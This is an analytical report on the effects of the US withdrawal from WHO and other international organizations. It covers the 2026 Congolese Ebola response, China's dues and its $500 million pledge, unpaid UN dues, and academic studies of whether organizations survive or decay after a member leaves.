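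Two days after the confirmation, Tedros declared an international public health emergency. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he noted that he was the first director-general to do so before convening the expert committee that advises on the decision. WHO had taken longer to declare an emergency in the Congolese outbreak of 2018–20, when the United States was a full member, than in any other outbreak that Think Global Health examined.

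Paying for the response was harder. In early June Tedros launched a $518 million plan. WHO's contingency fund, at its May level, could have covered less than 4 percent of that. Some Congolese health workers were treating patients without pay, according to South China Morning Post's *Congo’s health workers treat Ebola without pay as WHO seeks resources* (2026). The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, alleged that donors' pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in one week.

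CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported that by mid-July WHO still had less than half of the money it needed to fight Ebola. In September a WHO official said shortages of staff and money were hampering the response. The Congolese health ministry was taking over some centres despite having limited capacity to run them, according to BriefTea's *WHO warns staff and money shortages hinder Congo's Ebola response*.

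The response grew considerably over the following weeks but did not bring the outbreak under control. In November, Congo was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 720 deaths in the three weeks to mid-November, of which 452, or 63 percent, were outside treatment centres. Deaths at home suggest that health workers are still finding many patients too late. In *Ebola in DRC*, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières judged the outbreak out of control after six months.

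WHO regards insecurity, rather than a lack of money, as the greatest obstacle to the Ebola response in DR Congo. It had verified 81 attacks on health care by 12 November, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026). More American money would not have prevented the attack in North Kivu province that killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and kept other health workers from checking on over 1,000 people whom patients might have infected.

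Earlier experience only partly supports this view. The 2018–20 outbreak also took place amid fighting in eastern Congo, and it ended after about 3,500 cases. But responders then had both a vaccine that worked against that virus and much more American help, so it is hard to say how much of the difference each explains.

Other parts of the response have gone better. Kenya recorded nine cases, all linked to one traveller, and Nigeria recorded one. Both countries had contained the virus by November. A vaccine trial began in Congo on 23 October, and two experimental vaccines designed for the Bundibugyo virus are due to join it. The first results should come in early 2027.

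WHO kept its authority to issue alerts and advice, and governments still acted on its information. It was weaker in the field, where it needed cash and experienced people within days. The American exit reduced both, although the fighting and the lack of a vaccine would have made this outbreak very hard to stop anyway.

### New rules without Washington

While its budget shrank, WHO finished two sets of negotiations that had begun in 2021. One revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries detect and report outbreaks. Members approved the changes in May 2024, when the United States still took part, and the changes came into force in September 2025. The revised rules create a higher level of alert than any before, the "pandemic emergency". Tedros decided in May 2026 that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify as one.

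The other negotiation produced the pandemic agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Israel. The United States and Argentina did not take part in the vote.

The agreement is not yet in force because members must first settle an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would require countries to share samples of dangerous germs and data on them, and would entitle those countries to some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. A working group held its eighth meeting in September 2026, according to WHO's *Eighth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026). International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) reported that the talks will last until at least May 2027, two years after the vote. Members disagree mainly over how much drug companies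 must give in return for the samples, an issue that would have divided rich and poor countries with or without the United States.

The vote in May 2025 shows that a large majority could agree on a text without the United States. But it committed them to little, because they had not yet settled the hardest question. The rise in dues that month is stronger evidence of commitment, since governments have to pay the higher amount every year.

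Governments are also still competing to run WHO. Seven candidates to succeed Tedros took part in a first public forum in November 2026, and the Executive Board is due to cut the field to three in January.

### Argentina and the American alternatives

Argentina is the only country known to have followed the United States in leaving WHO. President Javier Milei's government announced its departure in February 2025, two weeks after Trump's order, and criticized WHO's handling of the pandemic in similar terms. The Assembly has neither accepted nor rejected the withdrawal. It has little financial effect because Argentina's share of dues is well below 1 percent. No other large contributor has left, and under the "78% model" none faced a higher bill that might have given it a reason to leave.

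The United States is trying to replace some of what it got from WHO. KFF reports that the administration has explored agreements with individual countries to get information about outbreaks, and has considered building its own global system for detecting and responding to them. Such agreements could give Washington direct access to samples and data from the countries that sign, but not from those that refuse, and an outbreak is most dangerous where a government has reason to hide it. Governments can also hide outbreaks from WHO, but nearly every country has accepted a duty to report to it.

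The United States can also reduce WHO's income after leaving by attaching conditions to the money it gives other organizations. In July 2026 Washington released $600 million for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and at the same time cut WHO off from Gavi's funding, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026).

KFF reports that some American states disagree with the withdrawal and are seeking direct partnerships with WHO. A state health department can exchange data and expertise with WHO, but it has no vote in the Assembly and owes no dues.

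## China and other donors as replacements for American money

China is the obvious country to ask for the missing money. It is charged the second-largest share of UN dues, and in May 2025 it promised WHO $500 million over five years. So far, its extra payments have been much smaller than the American payments that stopped, and several other rich governments are also cutting aid.

### A larger bill for China

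China's share of UN dues rose from 3.2 percent in 2010–12 to 7.9 percent in 2016–18, 12 percent in 2019–21 and 20 percent in 2025–27. It rose because the Chinese economy grew quickly, so China would owe this much even if the United States had never left a UN agency.

WHO began using the new scale in 2026. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* put China's WHO dues at $87.6 million for 2025 and $137.8 million for 2026, an increase of 57 percent. The American bill for 2025 was $130 million.

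WHO gains only about $17 million a year from the $50 million increase in China's dues. Because WHO raised everyone's dues by 20 percent, China would have owed about $105 million in 2026 even at its old share of 15 percent. The other $33 million comes from the rise in China's share to 20 percent, which reduced the shares that other countries, such as Brazil, have to pay.

At WHO's Executive Board in February 2025, China was one of only two states to oppose the general increase, citing a "sluggish" world economy. The Assembly approved the increase three months later.

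China gives WHO very little beyond its dues. The Star put its voluntary contributions at $3 million in 2025, down from a few years earlier. Ragazzi (2026), in *China's New Role in the World Health Organization*, lists voluntary contributions of $41 million from China and more than $1 billion from the United States for 2023. The US dues he lists for that year are about twice what the country owed, so his figures probably cover the two-year budget of 2022–23, which would put China's contributions at about $20 million a year.

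After the United States left UNESCO in 2018, China became the organization's largest payer, with more than 15 percent of the dues, according to *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign* (2026), given to a House of Representatives committee. China's best-known voluntary grant to UNESCO, a fund for training teachers in Africa that started in 2012, provided about $8 million over four years, compared with American dues of about $75 million a year.

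### The $500 million pledge

Liu Guozhong, a Chinese vice-premier, announced the pledge to WHO at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. Bernama's *CHINA PLEDGES US$500M TO WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION OVER NEXT 5 YEARS* (2025) quoted the Chinese mission in Geneva as saying that the sum included the increase in China's dues, some voluntary contributions, and projects paid for by a Chinese development fund. The mission did not say how much each part was worth. Several commentators, including Ragazzi, have instead treated all of the money as voluntary.

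If China's dues stay at their 2026 level for five years, the increase to that level accounts for $251 million of the $500 million pledge. China would owe that money even without the pledge. The remaining $249 million is about $50 million a year, and some of it may go to projects outside WHO's own budget.

American payments were far larger. Axios' *China looks to grow its influence over WHO* (2025) put them at $481 million in fiscal year 2023. Ragazzi's figure of $958 million for 2024–25 averages $479 million a year.

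| Money for WHO | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| American dues and grants, 2024–25 | 479 |
| American dues alone, 2025 | 130 |
| China's pledge, if it pays in full | 100 |
| China's pledge without the increase in its dues | 50 |
| Other pledges of May 2025, spread over four years | 43 |

The whole Chinese pledge would therefore replace about a fifth of the American money, and the part beyond dues about a tenth.

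In October 2026, 17 months after the announcement, the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times found that public records did not show how much of the pledge China had paid. WHO had left the pledge off its list of new donations in May 2025 because it was still working out the amount, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Donors pledge over $170mn to WHO ahead of US exit*. China is probably paying the increase in its dues, since it has to do so to stay in good standing. But its voluntary contributions were $3 million in 2025, which suggests that it had barely begun paying the rest of the pledge by the end of that year.

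An earlier Chinese pledge also sent little money through international organizations. In May 2020, President Xi Jinping promised $2 billion over two years to fight the pandemic. Of that, $100 million went to COVAX, the international scheme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries. Think Global Health called this China's largest voluntary pledge to an international organization up to then. China has preferred to help other countries directly, but it has cut back on that too, and by 2023 its spending on health projects abroad had fallen to $140 million, according to another Think Global Health article.

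### Paying late

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes China as a "consistent, reliable contributor" to WHO. China's payments to the UN itself have been less reliable. Global Governance Institute's *Reforming the UN during a financial crisis* (2025) attributes the UN's cash shortage to unpaid American dues and late Chinese dues. In the summer of 2025, the UN's budget chief expected to have to save at least $600 million from a $3.72 billion budget.

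The United States and China together owe 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. If the United States pays nothing and China pays near the end of the year, the UN has to run for most of the year on the other 58 percent. Late dues do less harm than unpaid ones because the money eventually comes in, but the UN has to cover the delay from the same reserves it needs to make up for the unpaid American dues.

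The habit extends beyond the UN's main budget. By 26 July 2026, China had paid only part of that year's dues to the CTBTO, which monitors the world for nuclear tests, according to the organization's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). It is unclear whether China has paid WHO on time. Sassmannshausen asked WHO in October whether China had paid its 2026 dues in full, but had received no answer when he published *China Confirms Song Li's WHO Leadership Bid* (2026).

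*Words Without Money* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) points out that China has also supported cuts to UN budgets. It is therefore unlikely to volunteer to pay another country's share.

### What China has gained

Many American supporters of the UN argue that China gains influence whenever the United States leaves. Yeo, whose organization lobbies for American funding of the UN, notes that between 2017 and 2021, when the first Trump administration was pulling back, candidates backed by China won the top posts at four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies. These deal with civil aviation, telecommunications, food and agriculture, and industrial development. An American led only one, the World Bank.

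The dates weaken this argument. Three of the four first won their posts between 2013 and 2015, before Trump took office, and were later re-elected. Only the head of the Food and Agriculture Organization was new. The United States also remained a member of the telecommunications and aviation agencies throughout.

Yeo has better evidence from 2022, after the Biden administration had returned to several UN bodies. The American candidate to lead the telecommunications agency, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a rival backed by Russia and China by 139 votes to 25, and a Colombian backed by the United States succeeded the Chinese head of the aviation agency. The United States had never left either agency, so active diplomacy probably mattered more in these elections than membership or dues.

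At UNESCO the American absence seems to have mattered more. Yeo says China used its position as the largest contributor to push for job training programmes in countries that had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad. In April 2026, with the United States due to leave at the end of the year, UNESCO appointed a Chinese professor, Qun Chen, to run its education work. Brookings' *As the US steps out of UNESCO, China steps up* (2026) predicts that the appointment will bring China's experience of regulating technology into UNESCO's discussions of AI in schools.

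China can also make such gains when the United States is present. UNESCO's members approved a new institute for science and technology education in Shanghai in November 2023, four months after the United States rejoined.

China has done less well in votes. Only nine other countries joined it in voting against the American return to UNESCO in 2023. It lost the argument over WHO's dues in 2025. In September of that year the United States asked the UN Security Council to authorize a force to fight gangs in Haiti. China cited unpaid American dues as a reason to doubt the plan, but the Council authorized the force.

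A harder test of China's influence comes in May 2027, when WHO's members choose a new director-general. China has nominated Song Li, a health official who trained at Peking University and Harvard. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Sassmannshausen that he saw no global desire for a Chinese candidate after COVID-19. A year earlier, he told Axios that he did not think China could buy influence at WHO and that he expected its contribution to be "short-term and marginal".

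Critics of the UN tend to think that China gets much credit for little money. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Daily Signal (2025) that WHO was "a cheap date" for China. He compared China's pledge of $500 million over five years with the $487 million that the United States had given in 2023 alone. His view fits the payments better than the idea that China is taking over the American role. But both views can be true, since China can gain posts and goodwill without replacing the money, and an agency may value even a small gift when its largest donor has left.

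### Many agencies short at once

When the ILO lost its American dues in 1977, 30 governments answered its appeal, and no other large agency was asking them to fill a similar gap. In June 2025, senior UN officials expected spending across the UN system to fall that year by 30 percent, or about $20 billion, from its 2023 peak of $68.5 billion. That decline affects nearly every agency that a substitute donor might want to help.

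The Global Governance Institute attributes the fall mostly to the United States but also to many other rich donors that are reducing their voluntary contributions. 9DASHLINE's *China and the shifting nature of global health governance* names Britain and members of the European Union among them. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Some of these governments are also paying higher dues to WHO, so a country can give more to an agency's core budget while giving less to its projects.

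On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them parts of the UN. The sums involved were small. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* compared the list with the 160 organizations that the United States had funded in 2023. The United States had left 22 of the 160, including WHO and UNESCO, which together had received $648 million, or 4 percent of American funding for the 160. Without WHO and UNESCO, the share was below 1 percent. About two thirds of the 66 bodies were not among the 160, in some cases because they were offices that a larger organization funded.

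The United States has saved much more by not paying organizations it still belongs to than by leaving others. The Center for Global Development found that American funding for the ten largest recipients, excluding NATO, fell from $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025. The $6.8 billion drop is more than ten times what all 22 abandoned organizations had received. Unpaid dues explain part of it. In the administration's budget documents, core funding for international organizations, which is mostly dues, fell from $4 billion in 2024 to an estimated $1.5 billion in 2025. Cuts to voluntary grants probably explain much of the rest.

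In 2025 the United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget. By April 2026, according to Yeo, it owed more than $2 billion, 95 percent of all the arrears. In August the administration told Congress that it would pay $725 million, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. That is slightly less than one year of American dues.

By 30 September the debt to the regular budget had fallen to $1.31 billion, so the payment had probably arrived. The United States owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Congressional Research Service figures in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt is much older than the present administration. Congress has limited American payments to 25 percent of peacekeeping costs since 1994, while the UN currently charges 26.15 percent.

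No other government took over the American share of the UN's bill. The UN responded by cutting its regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, and abolishing 2,900 posts. In October 2025 it began withdrawing a quarter of its peacekeepers, more than 13,000 people. The mission in eastern Congo shrank from nearly 10,500 soldiers to about 8,100, although the United States voted to extend it and wanted it to monitor a ceasefire that Washington had helped arrange.

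Yeo argues that the United States achieves more reform at the UN when it pays. The events of 2025 don't fit this very well. The United States paid nothing that year, yet the General Assembly made the largest cut in the regular budget's history and adopted several other measures that Washington had asked for. But the UN was short of cash and would have had to cut its spending anyway.

Congress has been more willing to pay than the administration. It approved nearly full funding for UN dues in fiscal year 2026, and Trump signed the bill. But the administration may still not pay, since it had earlier taken back $2 billion that Congress had approved for the UN and related accounts for 2025. This uncertainty also discourages substitute donors. A government that covers an American debt may find a few months later that Washington has paid after all, or that its own gift has made an American payment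 seem less urgent.

### The ILO's unpaid dues

The ILO has the same problem on a smaller scale. The United States owes it more than 173 million Swiss francs, according to IndustriALL. That is roughly two years of dues, the level at which a member normally loses its vote.

In some ways the ILO is in a worse position now than after the United States left in 1977. The United States paid its dues before leaving then, and the ILO could adopt a budget that didn't rely on American dues. Now the United States is still a member, and 22 percent of the ILO's budget for 2026–27 depends on whether it pays. The ILO also continued to receive project money in the 1970s, but in 2025 the American project grants were the first funding it lost. About 200 jobs ended with those projects, and the ILO later considered cutting nearly 300 more posts.

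Substitute donors are also harder to find now than in 1978. Donors then covered about 16 percent of the gap left by the United States. The same share today would be about $15 million of the $97 million the United States owes each year. West Germany was one of the more generous donors in 1978, but according to IndustriALL, Germany and China were both recently behind on their own dues.

### Foundations and earmarked money

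Some of the largest gifts now come from foundations. At WHO's pledging event in May 2025, donors promised at least $170 million for 2025 to 2028. The largest pledge listed in The Week's *WHO raises $170 million at high-level investment round* (2025) was $57 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of weight-loss drugs. WHO's announcement, republished by allAfrica, names the donor as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company. Switzerland pledged $40 million, Sweden $13.5 million and Qatar $6 million.

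Governments are no longer WHO's largest donors. Sassmannshausen reports that in 2025–26 China ranked fourth, behind the Gates Foundation, the European Commission and the World Bank. Those three are not WHO members, so they have no vote in the Assembly and owe no dues, which means they can stop giving without falling into arrears.

Foundations do not have enough spare money to replace the United States. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, thinks they cannot fill the gap the American withdrawal has left in global health. If donors keep all the pledges they made in May 2025, they will give about $43 million a year, less than a tenth of what the United States used to give.

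Most gifts to WHO are also earmarked. Only 4.1 percent of its voluntary contributions in 2022–23 came without conditions, according to another Health Policy Watch article. Earmarked money can keep a polio team at work while WHO closes a team that no donor has chosen to support. If one foundation loses interest in a disease, WHO may have to lay off its experts on that disease, even if member states want to keep them.

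CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports researchers' warning that relying on such funding leaves WHO open to the influence of outside donors. The Global Governance Institute complains more broadly that governments unhappy with UN members' joint decisions often pay for their own projects instead, and that over time these projects matter more than the joint decisions.

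Most American grants were earmarked too, so in that respect a foundation's gift can be a fair replacement for one if it supports the same work. American dues are much harder to replace with gifts, because WHO could spend them on anything in its budget. WHO made up most of the $130 million a year in lost American dues by raising its other members' dues. If it had relied on donors instead, and they had attached conditions as often as they did in 2022–23, it would have needed about $3.2 billion a year in gifts to get $130 million it could spend freely. That is about one and a half times its base budget of $2.1 billion a year.

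## What studies of many withdrawals found

The ILO, UNESCO and WHO all survived an American exit, but three organizations are too few to show how common that is. Political scientists who have compared hundreds of withdrawals conclude that organizations seldom cease to exist because a member leaves. Their findings are much less reassuring on measures other than survival.

### Withdrawals and deaths

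The broadest evidence comes from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which covers 532 organizations between 1909 and 2014. Of these, 136 died, meaning that they had fewer than three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved their secretariat. An organization replaced by a successor, as the trade agreement GATT was by the World Trade Organization (WTO), does not count as dead.

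Only 7 percent of the organizations that died had previously had a member withdraw, even decades earlier. Many withdrawals are minor. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, complaining about annual dues of $550,000, and later rejoined. Some withdrawals have nothing to do with discontent. In 2004, four countries, making up 63 percent of the members, left the Central European Free Trade Agreement because they were joining the European Union. The organization continued with new members.

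The study used a survival model to separate the effect of withdrawals from the effects of world wars and of an organization's size and subject. The model estimates the hazard, which is the risk that an organization will die in a given year if it has lasted until then. The average hazard was about 0.7 percent a year. A hazard ratio compares this risk between two groups. For example, a ratio of 2 for organizations that had just received a notice of withdrawal would mean they were twice as likely to die in the next year as similar organizations that had not, so their risk would be about 1.4 percent.

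After a withdrawal by any member, an organization's estimated risk of death was about 1.6 times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper presents this as support for the view that an average exit does not raise the risk. The estimate is too imprecise to establish that, because its margin of error runs from a 60 percent lower risk to a risk six times as high. The number of members leaving had no significant effect either, but that estimate also had a wide margin of error. The simple counts are better evidence for the paper's view. About 13 percent of withdrawals preceded a death at any later date, whereas 26 percent of all organizations died.

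### Founders and large economies

The results depend on which member left. The exit of a founding member had a coefficient of 1.664, which is the logarithm of a hazard ratio of about 5.3. The paper suggests that a founder takes legitimacy and institutional memory with it, so other members come to doubt the organization.

Even at five times the average risk, more than 96 percent of organizations would survive the year after a founder withdrew. The estimate also rests on very few deaths. The data contain 74 withdrawals by founders. At the average risk, about 0.5 deaths would be expected in the year after these withdrawals, so a ratio of 5.3 probably reflects only two or three actual deaths.

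In some cases, a founder left because of the same problems that ended the organization. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies founded in 1961, lost three founding members in 1974 and dissolved in 1985. Its members disagreed about relations with France and about the organization's purpose, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think these disagreements explain both the exits and the dissolution. The Warsaw Pact also lost founders before it dissolved, and the end of the Cold War caused both.

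The most surprising result is that organizations appeared more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The association was highly significant, with a coefficient of −36.989.

Taken literally, a coefficient of about −37 means that a powerful member's exit cuts an organization's risk of death to less than a ten-trillionth of its normal level, which no real event could do. A survival model produces such a number when one group contains no deaths. The best-fitting hazard ratio is then zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and the software stops at some large negative number. So almost certainly, no organization in the data died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit.

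It would not be remarkable if no organization died after a powerful member withdrew. The data contain 100 such withdrawals, and at a death rate of 0.7 percent a year, one would expect fewer than one death to follow. Chance alone would produce no deaths about half the time. The model also fits the data hardly any better with powerful members' exits than with exits by any member, which would be odd if powerful members' exits had an enormous effect. The coefficient for those exits therefore cannot measure a benefit, and its apparent precision is misleading.

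Powerful members left 51 organizations, and five of those organizations eventually died. That 10 percent death rate is well below the 26 percent for all organizations, but the comparison makes the 51 look more durable than they were, because many organizations die young, before a large member has had time to leave.

The definition of "powerful" is also broad. It covers any country whose economy is among the top 20 percent of the members' economies or among the three largest. In an organization of UNESCO's size, nearly 40 countries qualify, and most of them pay a tiny fraction of what the United States pays.

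Both results weaken when the authors date each withdrawal by the year it took effect rather than the year it was announced. The coefficients keep their signs but are no longer significant. The authors suggest that by the time a member leaves, the others have adapted. That fits WHO, which rewrote its budget during the notice year. But the estimates may simply be fragile, because they are based on so few organizations' deaths. The United States helped found UNESCO and WHO and has the largest economy of any member in both, so one of these results would predict that its exit harms them and the other would predict that it helps them.

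The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the 12 died, but at least one did. Their own table of examples lists the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982, as having died in 1990. The council is also missing from their five. The dataset they used omits the council's final years, which may explain the inconsistency.

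### Four paths after an exit

Many withdrawals are temporary. In the 2024 article, 40 percent of all departing states eventually rejoined, and the figure was 49 percent for powerful ones. In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put it at about half of all departing states. They sort the exits of powerful members into four paths, according to whether the organization reformed and whether the state came back:

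| | The state returned | The state stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| **The organization reformed** | Renegotiated re-entry: the United States and UNESCO, 1983–2003 | Remaining states band together: the United States and UNIDO, from 1995 |
| **It did not reform** | "Enlightened" re-entry: South Africa and the Food and Agriculture Organization, 1963–1993 | Potential crisis: most organizations survive, but all five deaths are here |

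South Africa left the Food and Agriculture Organization when other African states tried to take away its vote because of apartheid, and returned when apartheid ended. Domestic political change also explains why the United States cancelled its withdrawal from WHO under Biden. The American return to the ILO in 1980 is one of the renegotiated cases, although domestic politics also played a large part.

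UNESCO, the study's main example of renegotiated re-entry, fits the table less neatly. It reformed, but the United States stayed out for a decade after the State Department recommended rejoining. The same case can belong in either of two boxes, depending on whether reform caused the return or only came before it. The study also checked for reform in only some of the cases.

Researchers report that withdrawals are associated with a higher risk of the organization's death when the state does not return, and a lower risk when it does. This is weak evidence that returning helps, because a state cannot rejoin an organization that has died.

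The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which lost a quarter of its budget as a result. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, and other members banded together at first. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra voluntary money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, had followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a "virtual domino effect" and note that the exit of a powerful state makes further exits more likely, though most exits have no followers.

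China increased its contributions to UNIDO as Western governments left. In an interview in *Multilateralism without the United States* (Louis, 2025), the political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild said that China gradually gained influence over the agency and used it to promote its Belt and Road Initiative, until a new German head pushed back. UNIDO counts as a survivor because it still exists, but a government that stayed in 1996 to protect its investment may well see the outcome differently.

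The 2026 brief offers a more hopeful example. It suggests that WHO's members might not have managed to adopt the 2025 pandemic agreement with the United States taking part. That is possible, since a country that disagrees with most of the others can hold up a text. But even without the United States, the members have not yet settled the annex on sharing pathogens.

### Large secretariats and "zombies"

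Members' exits explain few of the deaths of international organizations. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) examined 150 organizations founded since 1815, of which 36 had died by 2014, and found that the strongest predictor of survival was the size of the secretariat. In its main model for the years since 1945, organizations with more than 50 permanent staff had about a ninth of the risk of death of smaller ones. Only four large organizations died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council and a bureau for computing policy. The first three died because of war, German rearmament or the end of the Cold War.

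Officials may help an organization survive because they can broker compromises between governments, find new tasks when old ones disappear and lobby for money. They also have jobs and pensions to protect. By contrast, treaty clauses meant to make an organization flexible, including exit clauses, had no clear effect on survival.

There are two reasons to be careful with the finding about staff. First, governments give large secretariats to organizations they value, and Debre and Dijkstra accept that this could explain part of the pattern. Second, they had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. For the rest, they coded an organization as small if other descriptions gave no sign of a large staff, so some failed organizations may count as small because they left few records.

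The threshold of 50 staff is also of little use for assessing the ILO, UNESCO or WHO, which employ thousands. WHO could lose a quarter of its staff and still be far above the threshold.

An organization can also survive without doing much. In work from 2018 cited by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the political scientist Julia Gray studied 67 regional economic organizations. She called some of them "zombies" because they carried on after they had stopped bringing their members any major benefit. She also found that good staff made an organization more vital. Having many staff is different, since a large secretariat might keep a zombie going for decades.

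Researchers can read the same case in opposite ways. UNESCO after 2011 and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, after 2018 both survived but were short of money. Debre and Dijkstra mention them as examples of secretariats that kept their organizations running when American money stopped, while Heinkelmann-Wild uses them as examples of decay.

### Resilience and decay after American exits

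*After Exit*, a conference paper by Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), applies a higher standard than survival to 115 cases in which the United States abandoned an international organization or agreement between 1945 and 2020. The cases include formal exits, complete funding cuts and refusals to ratify a treaty that the United States had signed, so UNESCO's loss of American dues in 2011 counts as a withdrawal.

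He compared each institution over the ten years before and after the American withdrawal, or over fewer years for recent cases. He counted an institution as resilient if membership, commitment and regular meetings all held steady or improved, and as in decay if at least one declined. Commitment meant that states paid their contributions or, for agreements, did not publicly reject the rules.

About 65 percent of the institutions were resilient. The share was higher among organizations (40 of 50, or 80 percent) than among agreements (36 of 65, or 55 percent). These counts add up to 76 resilient cases, one more than the study's stated total.

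The gap between organizations and agreements is plausible because an organization has scheduled meetings and staff who can look for money, while an agreement may have only its members' willingness to keep to it.

He then estimated how four characteristics changed the probability of resilience, holding the others constant:

| Characteristic | Change in the probability of resilience | How he measured it |
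|---|---|---|
| Institutionalization | +38 percentage points | An index of features such as precise rules, a large secretariat, monitoring and enforcement |
| Hegemonic relevance | −29 points | His own judgement, from newspapers, think tank reports and academic work |
| Human rights content | +28 points | Existing datasets, which he completed himself |
| Each additional power taking part | +2.5 points | An index of military, economic and social strength and of independence from the United States; G20 membership for years after 2008 |

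The 38 points are probably the difference between an institution with none of the features in the index and one with all of them, because three gains of that size would exceed 100 percent. The effect of each additional power looks small, but the probability of resilience differs by about 62 points between an institution with no other powers and one with the most.

Governments might be less likely to leave an organization that works on human rights because they find it embarrassing to abandon one in public. Even autocratic governments claim to support human rights, and campaigners will criticize those that leave.

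### Hegemonic relevance

The concept that matters most for new agreements is hegemonic relevance, the degree to which an agreement's purpose depends on the leading state's participation, or to which that state can undermine it from outside. Other members can, at least in principle, replace the leading state's dues, but they cannot reduce its nuclear arsenal or carbon emissions for it.

A hegemon (the most powerful state) can harm an agreement in two ways after leaving. It can do nothing about the problem the agreement addresses, which then remains partly unsolved because the hegemon is a large part of it. Or it can pressure the remaining members, as the United States did after leaving the nuclear deal with Iran. Heinkelmann-Wild combined both in a single yes-or-no variable, so his estimate of −29 points does not show which is worse.

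He decided case by case whether the United States was relevant, based on whether his sources broadly portrayed cooperation without it as pointless and whether the country had undermined the institution or threatened to. Many such sources date from after the exit, and a journalist who has watched an agreement fall apart is more likely to write that it could never have worked without Washington. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from hindsight. When he instead used the size of the American economy, a more objective measure, the effect disappeared. He concludes that relevance depends on the issue and so requires detailed judgement. This is reasonable, since a large economy matters more to a trade agreement than to a treaty on torture, but the result then depends on one researcher's reading of the sources.

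The other variables have similar weaknesses. Institutionalization was significant only as a combined index. A large secretariat alone had no significant effect, which fits poorly with what Debre and Dijkstra found, though they were explaining why organizations die rather than why they decay. The count of powers includes every powerful member, even those unwilling to lead. The model also has ten variables, which is a lot for only 40 cases of decay.

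Deciding whether an organization was resilient also takes judgement. One sign of commitment to an organization was that other states filled the gap in its budget. Applied strictly, this rule would classify the ILO as in decay in 1978–79, even though its membership grew and its meetings continued.

His own later figures show how much such decisions matter. In *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, an essay on his finished dissertation, Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) reported on 110 cases and used three categories instead of two. Support from other states remained stable in 32 cases (29 percent). The institution survived but showed signs of decay in 62 (56 percent) and failed in 16 (14 percent).

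The share of institutions coded as stable fell from 65 percent in the older figures to 29 percent in the newer ones, although the number of cases hardly changed. The newer figures deserve more weight because they come from the completed research and better fit the histories of UNESCO and WHO, which both survived with large losses. The estimates in the table above use the older coding, so they are best read as a guide to direction, not size.

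Some of the stable cases were easy tests. The essay counts WHO in 2020 as one, although that withdrawal never took effect.

### Who led instead

In *After Exit*, an unpublished book manuscript with the same title as the 2021 paper, Heinkelmann-Wild puts more emphasis on people and governments. He argues that institutions are resilient when other Western governments and the institutions' own officials take over leadership. He draws on statistics, four case studies, and more than 60 interviews and background conversations with senior officials.

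Heinkelmann-Wild argues that a new leader needs the credibility to persuade others that the institution is still worth having, and enough money or power to make up for what the United States took away. No single government can match the United States, so the leader has to assemble a group. When Washington blocked the WTO's appeals court, the European Union organized a coalition to set up a substitute. Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that China let the EU lead because it knew others would trust the Europeans more.

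This helps explain why WHO and UNESCO have not collapsed even though China has replaced so little of the American money. It also shows a limit of the 2021 model, which gives China, Russia and Germany equal weight as potential leaders. The claim is hard to test, however, because when an institution survives, one can nearly always find a Western government or an official who worked to save it. Showing how much leadership achieves by itself would require cases in which equally determined efforts failed.

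The argument also depends on Western governments being willing to act. Heinkelmann-Wild maintains in *The West Must Act Decisively* (2026) that their active support was crucial during Trump's first term, when they gave in to some American demands and resisted others. But in a 2025 LMU interview, *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test*, he said that Europe was doing less this time. He blamed the rise of right-wing populists, the after-effects of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine, which has shifted money to defence and made European governments afraid to provoke Washington.

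### The exits that did not happen

All these studies have a selection problem, because states choose which organizations to leave. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that even under Trump the United States tended to leave institutions where it could neither shape nor block decisions. It stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, and on the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. The data therefore include few exits from the institutions where American influence was greatest, so the survival of other organizations is poor evidence of how these would fare if the United States left.

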